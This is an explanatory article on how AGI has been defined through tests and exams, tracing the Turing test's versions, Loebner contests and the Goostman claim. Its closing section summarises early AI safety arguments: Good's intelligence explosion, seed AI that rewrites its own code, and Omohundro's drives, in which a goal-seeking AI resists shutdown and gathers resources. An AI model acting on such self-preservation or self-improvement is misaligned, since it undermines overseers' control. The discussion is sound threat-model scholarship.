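# Defining AGI by conversation and exams, and how the definitions changed

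## What an operational definition of AGI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, human-like competence across many kinds of task. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, which can do only one kind of thing, such as play chess. Most researchers would accept this description, but they disagree about how broad and how good the competence must be, and which humans to compare it with. In September 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser pointed out in response, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so. *Artificial General Intelligence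 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold.

An operational definition names a test and states which observable result decides whether a term applies. In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question "can machines think?" with a question about a conversation, and later writers have used examinations and lists of tasks in the same way. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on a test result, although it is harder to agree on what to conclude from it.

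### The ability, the test and the pass mark

A driving test shows the difference between a concept, a test of it and a pass mark. The ability to drive is a broad concept that includes handling ice, darkness, heavy traffic and a child who runs out between parked cars. No examiner can observe all of that, so the test is a short sample, on ordinary roads and usually in ordinary weather. The pass mark is the rule that turns the examiner's notes into a yes or a no, for example "no dangerous error and no more than a set number of small ones". A licensing authority can lengthen the route or allow fewer small errors without changing what it means to be able to drive.

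AI research has the same layers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task that stands for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim the makers base on the score. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one. Someone still has to say what percentage would amount to being able to reason, and benchmark makers often don't.

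The pass mark for AGI has at least two parts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, distinguishes the breadth of tasks that a system masters from the minimum performance it must reach on them. A system can do well on one and poorly on the other. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at a very narrow job, while the first large language models (programs that learn from text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, concludes that those early models were already general. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the same article, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. This adds a condition about how the system learns, which scores for breadth and performance do not measure.

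"Human-level" does not set a clear pass mark either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) similarly objects that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Each of these gaps can change the verdict. To show this, Aguilera Briones tested one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on stages of capability, psychological test profile and efficiency in learning new skills did not, and those based on economic effect gave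 no verdict because evidence that the systems replace workers was lacking. The exercise is only an illustration, since one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Still, it shows that calling a system AGI conveys little unless the speaker states the pass mark.

### What passing proves and what failing proves

A condition is sufficient for something if meeting it guarantees the thing, and necessary if the thing cannot occur without it. The claim that passing a test proves AGI treats passing as sufficient, while the claim that failing disproves AGI treats passing as necessary. These claims are separate, so evidence against one does not refute the other. For example, a candidate who has rehearsed a single route may pass a driving test and still be unable to drive across a strange town, so passing is not quite sufficient for being able to drive.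 A competent driver from abroad may fail because of habits learned driving on the other side of the road, so passing is not strictly necessary either.

Chess shows the difference between a necessary and a sufficient test of general intelligence. One might reasonably expect a general intelligence to be able to learn chess, which would make chess a necessary test. It is not a sufficient one, because IBM's Deep Blue played chess very well but could do nothing else. Someone who said "no machine is AGI until it can play chess" could consistently deny that Deep Blue was AGI after it won, but someone who said "a machine that beats the world champion is AGI" could not. Whether sceptics can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts depends a good deal on which kind of claim they originally made.

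Strictly speaking, an operational definition makes both claims at once. The physicist P. W. Bridgman, who set out the doctrine of operationalism in 1927, held that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). On that view, a machine that passed the chosen test would be AGI, and the test could not be wrong, because being AGI would mean nothing more than passing it. Few people accept this view. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that Bridgman's equation "cannot be taken literally", in a passage from *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces.

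The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a more modest view. He used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a stated purpose. Aguilera Briones applies this to AGI, asking what the concept would need to do for its users instead of what it really means. On this view, a test can be a good or bad stand-in for the concept. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines the term by a collection of cognitive tasks, is cautious in this way. It gives sample questions for each task and warns that answering them correctly does not mean a system has solved the task.

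If a test result is only evidence of AGI, a determined critic can always argue that the machine passed for the wrong reason, and then the definition can't be used to settle whether the machine is AGI. The best protection is to state beforehand which results would count as success, which would count as failure, and what would void the test.

### Why a human exam may measure something else in a machine

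Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured its target. At least some of the questions in 38.2% of the benchmarks came from human exams or other existing sources, and this reuse introduces distortions. For instance, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a language model will handle larger numbers.

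A test validated on people may not be reliable for computer programs. In the driving test, the examiner watches the candidate at only a handful of junctions, because people who manage those usually manage the rest. The examiner also doesn't need to check that the candidate can see, fears collisions and has spent years watching traffic. A program could drive the same route without an error and get the same result, but it may still brake for a shadow the next morning, since nobody has established that programs with the tested skill also have the others.

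Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving AI human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may show a number, but the arm has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. They argue that designers calibrate psychological tests on a particular population. The designers write questions, try them on a sample of the people the test is meant for, check statistically whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts, and revise the questions until the fit is good. A score has its meaning within that population and may not mean the same thing outside it.

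The statistical model makes the requirement exact. Let *X*ᵢ be the score on question *i* and ξ the hidden trait, say reasoning ability. Then

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is a baseline for the question, εᵢ is noise, and λᵢ, the factor loading, expresses how strongly the trait shows in the answer. Measurement invariance holds if people or machines with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Researchers can test for it: they estimate the baselines and loadings once from human answers and once from machine answers, and compare. If the loadings differ, equal scores no longer point to equal amounts of the trait, and the machine may not have the trait in question at all.

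Some similarities between human and machine scores are weak evidence of a shared trait. On personality questionnaires with a scale from 1 to 5, human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Such questionnaires score some questions in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can also score near the middle and look human. Sühr and colleagues conclude that similar totals are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shared trait. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's rule that a good theory should face "grave danger" from its tests, and a comparison that a model can pass by repeating one answer poses little danger. They also report that questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, the subject of *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), do not transfer to language models. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025)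 reaches a similar conclusion for personality and values. It also describes a result closer to the ability tests that matter for AGI. OpenAI's model o3 and other leading reasoning models matched human accuracy, but often by using shortcut rules that the test's designers had not intended.

Most of this evidence concerns personality and attitudes, so it may not all apply to exams in law or physics. A defender of exams could also fairly argue that AGI depends on what a machine can do, so it doesn't matter whether the machine answers the exam questions the way a human would. But calling a machine "general" is a claim about tasks that aren't on the exam. Exams were calibrated on humans, which justified using a human candidate's score to infer their ability at other tasks. That inference has to be justified separately for machines, by checking whether their scores predict their performance on other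 tasks.

### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was worried about arms races. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could replace people in work that ranged from running a mine to planning a battle. This definition gives a clear criterion based on what the systems can be used for, but it has no test procedure or pass mark.

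The phrase attracted little attention, and a second group later arrived at it independently. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he was editing a book on ambitious AI projects with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title was too provocative, since narrow AI is real AI too, and wrote to friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells the same story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and adds that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

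Accounts of the coinage differ in small ways, and the recollections support no date more precise than "around 2002". Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur, told an Intel interviewer that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the phrase together for a book written in 2002, while a biography, The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss*, dates the coinage to 2001. DeepMind's *The road to AGI* credits Legg alone. Goertzel remembers the book as a 2005 publication, but Springer published it in 2007. He also says in one account that he first met Gubrud at the 2009 AGI conference, and in the other that they met at the second such conference, "in 2010", but the second conference was in 2009, as the series has run every year since 2008.

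The reason for coining the term AGI is better documented than the date. Goertzel wanted to distinguish work on broad, human-level intelligence from the specialised programs that then made up the field, and he says he also hoped to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He liked that the term echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from IQ tests, though he conceded that no real system would be totally general. The conferences he helped found were deliberately neutral about how to build such a machine. AGI therefore began as the name of a goal, and other people proposed tests for it later.

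### Four ways in which a definition can change

Definitional drift is change over time in what a term requires. It helps to distinguish changes in the wording, the test, the pass mark and how people interpret the result. The first row of the table draws on *AGI*, a note by the AI evaluation organisation METR that gives Gubrud's definition alongside the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

| Kind of change | Illustration |
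|---|---|
| A new criterion under the old word | Gubrud's AGI could replace human minds in industry and war; OpenAI's has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. |
| A new word for the old criterion | Goertzel's "AGI" meant very nearly what the inventor Ray Kurzweil had been calling "strong AI". |
| A new reading of the same criterion | The text still says "human-level", but readers now picture a leading specialist where they used to picture an ordinary adult. |
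| A new criterion for a new purpose | Anthropic's safety policy made autonomous AI research a threshold for stronger safeguards, whether or not the system counts as AGI. |

Actual cases are often mixed. For example, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from expert surveys, is both a new term and a criterion for a new purpose, because survey respondents need wording they can attach a date to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines one version of HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

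A change in how people read a definition is the hardest kind to detect, because the text stays the same. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today mean what he would call superintelligence, or intelligence well beyond the human level. To show that a particular person had raised the standard in this way, one would need to compare how that person applied the same words to machines at two different dates. Readers can also mistake new criteria written for a new purpose for a change of mind. For example, a safety threshold and a survey question may look like successive versions of one definition if they are compared by date, even though they serve different purposes.

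## Conversation as the test of machine intelligence, 1950–2014

In a Turing test, judges converse by text with hidden partners and try to tell a machine from a human. Alan Turing, a British mathematician who had helped lay the theoretical groundwork for computing in the 1930s, proposed the test in 1950. For decades afterwards, people who wanted a public sign that a machine had reached human-level intelligence tended to choose some version of it. The versions differed in length, judges and pass mark, so the same program could pass one and fail another.

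### Turing's game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with a game within a paragraph. Answering the question would have required definitions of "machine" and "think". If he took those from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the answer, which he thought absurd.

In the first form of the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. Some readers have concluded that the machine has to impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, thinks this unlikely, because a man takes the woman's part later in the paper.

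The players type their answers, which keeps voice and appearance out of the contest, and the machine may lie. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later writes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because perfect accuracy would give it away.

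Turing also raised the objection that a machine might lose his game because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Passing is therefore meant to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, described the proposal as a "simple operational definition of intelligence", and many others have read it that way. Copeland finds no support for this reading in the text. A true operational definition would also make passing necessary, and Turing said outright in a 1952 radio discussion that he did not want to define thinking.

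### The 70 per cent figure

In a passage he introduced as "my own beliefs", Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine that only just met this forecast would still lose most of its games, since interrogators would identify it correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed at random.

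Later commentators have nevertheless used the figure as a pass mark. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes this standard and two others. Some people require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and a three-party experiment with language models in 2025 also used chance as its benchmark. Others compare the machine with the man in the man-and-woman game, and require interrogators to be wrong about the machine as often as they are about the man. A program that fooled interrogators in 35% of games would pass the 30% mark implied by Turing's forecast but fall short of chance. It would also fail the comparison with male players if they fooled interrogators in 40% of games.

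Turing's own pass mark is most plausibly the comparison with the man–woman game, because it is the question he said would replace "Can machines think?". He also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. That makes the 70% figure a threshold too, but for judging whether he had predicted progress correctly. He did not say how long the game must last or how many rounds it must have.

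Turing's descriptions of the test varied. In 1948 he sketched a restricted version in which the interrogator plays chess against a person and a program. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) is a BBC radio discussion of another version, with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In this version, a jury instead of a single interrogator questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes the machine. To pass, the machine has to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. When Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot uses this reply to reject the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The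 1950 and 1952 forecasts are compatible if the 1950 figure described a stage on the way to passing.

### Why conversation seemed to cover everything

Turing chose conversation because questions and answers can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His specimen questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The interrogator can choose each question after seeing the last answer, which a written exam does not allow. Turing compared this to the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a machine about a line in its sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The machine replies that "a spring day" would not scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and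 the machine has to explain why the comparison would still be unwelcome.

Researchers later made a stronger claim, that language is "AI-complete". The term dates from the 1980s and is usually attributed to the AI researcher Fanya Montalvo. It imitates "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computation. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a certain large class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for all of them. By analogy, solving an AI-complete problem would require solving the central problems of artificial intelligence.

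Pronouns show why understanding language seemed so hard. Proudfoot gives the example "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless" and asks who was defenseless. The answer is Lincoln, but if "furious" replaces "defenseless", "he" refers to Booth, although the grammar is the same. To tell which man is meant, a reader has to know something about guns, motives and victims. Since other sentences depend on knowledge of cooking, inheritance law or jealousy, it was natural to suppose that a machine would need all of common sense before it could hold a conversation.

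However, the analogy with NP-completeness is loose. Mathematicians can prove that one problem translates into another, but nobody has proved that every kind of intelligent performance translates into conversation. Turing himself let players boast about their strength or heroism but did not let the interrogator demand a practical demonstration. A conversation can therefore test what someone knows about surgery but not whether they can operate. As with exams, inferring a machine's other abilities from good conversation required separate evidence, and no one could check the inference until a machine could talk well.

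### The objections and their replies

Turing devoted nearly half of his paper to objections, including a group of predictions about machines of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". X could be having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly or doing something really new. He thought people were generalising from the limited machines they had seen. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that some of these demands are chauvinistic, since an intelligent creature from another planet might not care for strawberries. People were already asking for learning and originality in 1950, so a critic who asks for them today is not necessarily changing the criteria.

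Jefferson had objected in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can feel another person's thoughts either, and that we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". The philosopher John Searle gave the objection a new form in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book, receiving Chinese characters through a slot. He doesn't know Chinese, but he uses the book to choose which characters to pass back, and his answers look to readers outside like a native speaker's. Searle argued that a computer running a conversational program likewise manipulates symbols by their shapes and understands nothing.

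The usual answer to Searle is that he is only one component, and that the whole system of man, book and papers understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His critics answer that his head would then contain a second system, whose understanding he doesn't share. The dispute is about whether following the right process is enough for understanding, which no conversation could settle. It matters less to a definition of AGI based on what a machine can do. If the room answered every question in chemistry and law correctly and at a useful speed, it would be competent in those subjects whether or not anything in it understood them.

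A related objection is that a machine could pass the test without thinking, by looking up its answers. A conversation of fixed length can go in only a finite number of ways, so someone could in principle store a sensible reply for each and have the machine search the list. The objection is usually named after the philosopher Ned Block, who published a version in 1981, but Copeland traces it to the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956.

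The reply is that no such machine could exist. An interrogator who types just 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can produce 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, sequences. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Copeland adds that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world, because he was not offering a definition that had to hold in every conceivable world. This seems right as a defence of the test as evidence, but it does not answer Block's conceptual point that how a machine produces its answers matters to whether it is intelligent. A smaller version of the machine is also feasible, since a programmer can store replies to the openings that judges are most likely to try.

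Robert French, a cognitive scientist, made the opposite criticism in 1990, arguing that the test was too hard. His "subcognitive" questions probe associations that people pick up without noticing. An interrogator might poll ordinary people on how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, then ask the same question in the test. French thought that only a machine that had lived a human life would respond as humans do. The test would then detect human intelligence specifically. It would be like islanders who had seen no flying animal except the seagull deciding that nothing flies unless it is indistinguishable from a seagull.

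Turing had already conceded that a thinking machine might fail, so French's argument is compatible with the claim that passing is sufficient. But it makes the test less useful, because many intelligent machines would fail it. One possible reply is to exclude such questions. Proudfoot holds that Turing's test disallows trick questions of the kind computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, but when Turing was asked in 1952 what a judge might ask, he answered "Anything". Another reply is that human associations leave traces in writing, so a machine might learn them from text without having lived a human life. In 1990 nobody could try this on a large scale.

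The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted to add bodily action to the Turing test. His hierarchy of tests begins with t1, which covers fragments of human ability, such as playing one game. T2 is the ordinary Turing test, which he compares to having a pen pal, and T3 also requires the machine to match everything a person can do in the physical world. T4 adds the same internal workings, and T5 requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a human in every observable respect. Harnad prefers T3, partly because he thinks Searle's argument defeats T2. In a text-only system, words connect only to other words, while a robot that picks up an apple when asked has some connection to apples.

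Turing would probably have resisted a test that required a body. He saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education needs only some means of two-way communication. Which test is better depends on the concept of intelligence it is meant to measure. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI included systems that could run a mine, and a test conducted only in writing gives little direct evidence of that ability.

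### ELIZA and the first contests

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed ELIZA, the first famous conversational program, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1965. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, then used a template attached to that keyword to return part of the sentence with the pronouns swapped. If it found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist, who can plausibly turn every statement into a question. Weizenbaum was surprised by how readily people confided in it.

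Kenneth Colby's program PARRY, from the early 1970s, simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) reports the usual explanation that paranoid patients also give unresponsive and disconnected answers. Weizenbaum mocked the result by claiming to have perfectly simulated an autistic patient who never responds, using only a typewriter with no computer attached.

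Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded an annual contest modelled on Turing's test. The first took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, with Shieber as a referee. The organisers knew that no program could withstand unrestricted questioning, so they limited each conversation to a single topic and told the judges to avoid "trickery or guile". They advertised in a newspaper for judges and chose ten people with no special knowledge of computing. They planned for six programs, four human participants and conversations of about 15 minutes. The equipment failed, and the contest went ahead with two human participants and about seven minutes for each conversation. Each judge ranked the hidden partners from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were human.

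The two humans ranked highest on average, but five of the ten judges classified Joseph Weintraub's program as human. Across all six programs, the judges made eight such errors in total in 60 judgements. The topic for Weintraub's program was "whimsical conversation", so a nonsensical reply could pass as whimsy. Three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them on the grounds that no human would know so much. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until the prize committee threatened to sue. The program arguably met the standard of fooling 30% of judges in a few minutes, but its methods were crude and much like ELIZA's, which is good evidence that this standard is too low.

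Shieber concluded that the contest had no clear purpose. Turing's argument depends on unrestricted conversation, so a pass under restricted rules does not support the conclusion that the machine is intelligent. Restricting the topic also did not simplify the task in a principled way. The referees debated whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was still about Washington. A judge asked the Shakespeare enthusiast why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", a question that requires knowledge of both Shakespeare and New York politics. The difficulty of separating one subject from others supports Turing's view of how much conversation can cover.

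Shieber also thought the Loebner Prize rewarded the wrong work. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, established in 1959, succeeded in 1977 because the basic science already existed. Shieber imagined a similar annual prize in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and his rivals respond by building bigger springs, because no one can invent the aerofoil in a year. *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) summarises Loebner's reply, which defended the contest as a way of measuring the state of the art.

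By the late 1990s the organisers had dropped the topic restriction. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes rules that controlled typing speed so that judges could not identify machines by their fast replies. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, gave opinions about President Clinton and narrowly beat a program that posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The contest eventually had three medals. Bronze went each year to the most human-like program. Loebner reserved silver and $25,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a human in a text-only test, and gold and $100,000 for one that also succeeded with sound and images. No program had won silver or gold when the contest was last held, in 2019.

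### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that none would, with $20,000 at stake. They tried to write rules that simple tricks could not satisfy. Kurzweil (2002) notes in *A wager on the Turing test* that Turing did not specify how long the questioning should last or how sophisticated the judges should be. The rules also state that a pass is supposed to show human-level intelligence.

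Each trial has three judges, three human participants and one computer. Every judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The humans try to seem human, and all candidates may invent a life story. To pass, the computer must be taken for a human by at least two judges, and when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member appoints the judges.

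With only three judges, luck still matters. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of taking the computer for a human, as in Turing's forecast, the chance that at least two of the three do so is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. If the computer is instead indistinguishable from the humans, and each judge picks one of the four candidates at random as the machine, the computer fools each judge with probability 3/4 and at least two of them with probability 27/32, or about 84%. It would still fail about one trial in six on the judges' verdicts alone, without counting the ranking. Kurzweil and Kapor require at least three trials in a session but do not state how many the computer must win.

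Still, two hours is long enough for a judge to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something or notice that its life story has changed. Forecasters later adopted a two-hour test for some questions about AGI. The bet was open in October 2025, when forecasters answering the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put Kurzweil's chances at 85%.

### Eugene Goostman

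On 7 June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human after five-minute conversations. Three programmers had started developing it in St Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges were inclined to forgive bad grammar and gaps in general knowledge. The organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, took the pass mark to be 30% and announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program had fallen just short of that mark two years earlier, when it fooled 29% of the judges at another event.

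| Version | Length | Judges | Human participants | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Not fixed; five minutes in his forecast | One interrogator per game | One, who helps the interrogator | Interrogators are wrong as often as in the man–woman game |
| Turing, 1952 | Not fixed | A jury | A man in some rounds, in place of the machine | A "considerable proportion" of the jury is taken in |
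| Loebner Prize, 1991 | About 7 minutes | 10 | 2 | None; the program with the best average rank wins |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet, 2002 | 2 hours per interview | 3 | 3 | Fools 2 of 3 judges and equals or outranks 2 of 3 humans |
| Goostman event, 2014 | 5 minutes | 30 | One alongside the program in each test | More than 30% of judges fooled, on the organiser's reading |

Copeland published a rebuttal within three days, and Proudfoot also denied that Goostman had passed. The main problem was the pass mark, which treated Turing's forecast as his criterion for passing. Two-thirds of the judges had identified the program correctly, and the organiser's mark did not depend on how often a man passes as a woman under the same conditions. The sample was also small. Fooling ten out of 30 judges is compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 51%, and if two of the ten had decided differently,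 the result would have been 27%.

Critics also complained about the persona, but this objection is weaker than it looks. In 1952 Turing said that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to appear more human, and pretending to be a foreigner with a poor command of the language is such a trick. A judge with enough time can get past it by asking the boy about his school, or by explaining a game to him and then playing it, but five minutes leaves little time for that.

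The Daily Dot pointed out that the event did not settle the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which called for much longer interviews and required the program to convince two of three judges. Kurzweil had reason to welcome an early pass, but he talked to Goostman himself, posted the transcript and found it lacking. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

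## What early AI safety writers meant by general intelligence, 1965–2014

The people who ran Turing-test contests wanted to know whether a program could pass for human. A smaller group of writers asked what would follow if someone built a machine more intelligent than any human, and whether people could control it. Many researchers now regard these writers as the founders of AI safety, though the earliest wrote decades before the field had that name. They described intelligence by what a machine could do with it, and each of their arguments depends on the machine having certain abilities, not on a judge's verdict.

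### A machine that designs better machines

Turing predicted in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments). He expected machines to take control at some stage. The best-known account of how this might happen is the 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

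Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

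Good's definition of ultraintelligence covers every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on the ability to design better machines. A machine with that ability could start the explosion even if it wrote poor poetry and so failed to meet his definition. Being able to talk well on every subject would not be enough without it.

Good also had to explain why anyone would pay for such a machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that, for double the cost, the machine could be ultraintelligent, and that people who raised Bowden's objection had overlooked the intelligence explosion. To suggest what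 the machine would be worth, he cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. The factor of two was a guess. If an ultraintelligent machine cost a thousand times as much as a human-level one, Bowden's objection would be harder to dismiss.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge argued that animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran these simulations even faster would speed up progress further, including progress in making more intelligent machines. Vinge said he would be surprised if such machines appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

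Vinge had more than speed in mind. He called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. He was also unimpressed by test scores. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence", as an example of how computers already amplified human intelligence, but he still placed the singularity years in the future. He listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among the signs that it was getting closer.

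In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, proposed a different starting point for the intelligence explosion. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *Creating Friendly AI* he described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand, modify and improve itself. It would not need enormous intelligence at the outset, because it would reach that level by rewriting its own code. A machine could therefore be well below human level in most subjects and still be a cause for concern if it was good enough at AI programming. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the same institute, instead described the explosion as a chain of events that begins with human-level AI and leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond it.

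### Goals and the means to pursue them

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro explained why an AI might do more than answer questions and follow instructions, which could make an intelligence explosion dangerous. He took an AI to be a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. If it is at all sophisticated, it can also predict the consequences of its actions. His example was a robot built to play chess, which could work out that it will win no games while switched off and that it would play better with more computing power. It would therefore have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and improve its own program, even though nobody had given it those aims.

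Deep Blue did none of this because it could foresee only positions on a chessboard. Omohundro's robot has to know that it is a machine in a room, that it runs on electricity and that someone can turn it off. The argument therefore assumes that the robot has general knowledge of the world, even when its goal is as narrow as winning at chess, but not that it is hostile. The Singularity Institute likewise dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and thought the more plausible danger was competition for the scarce resources that people need to survive.

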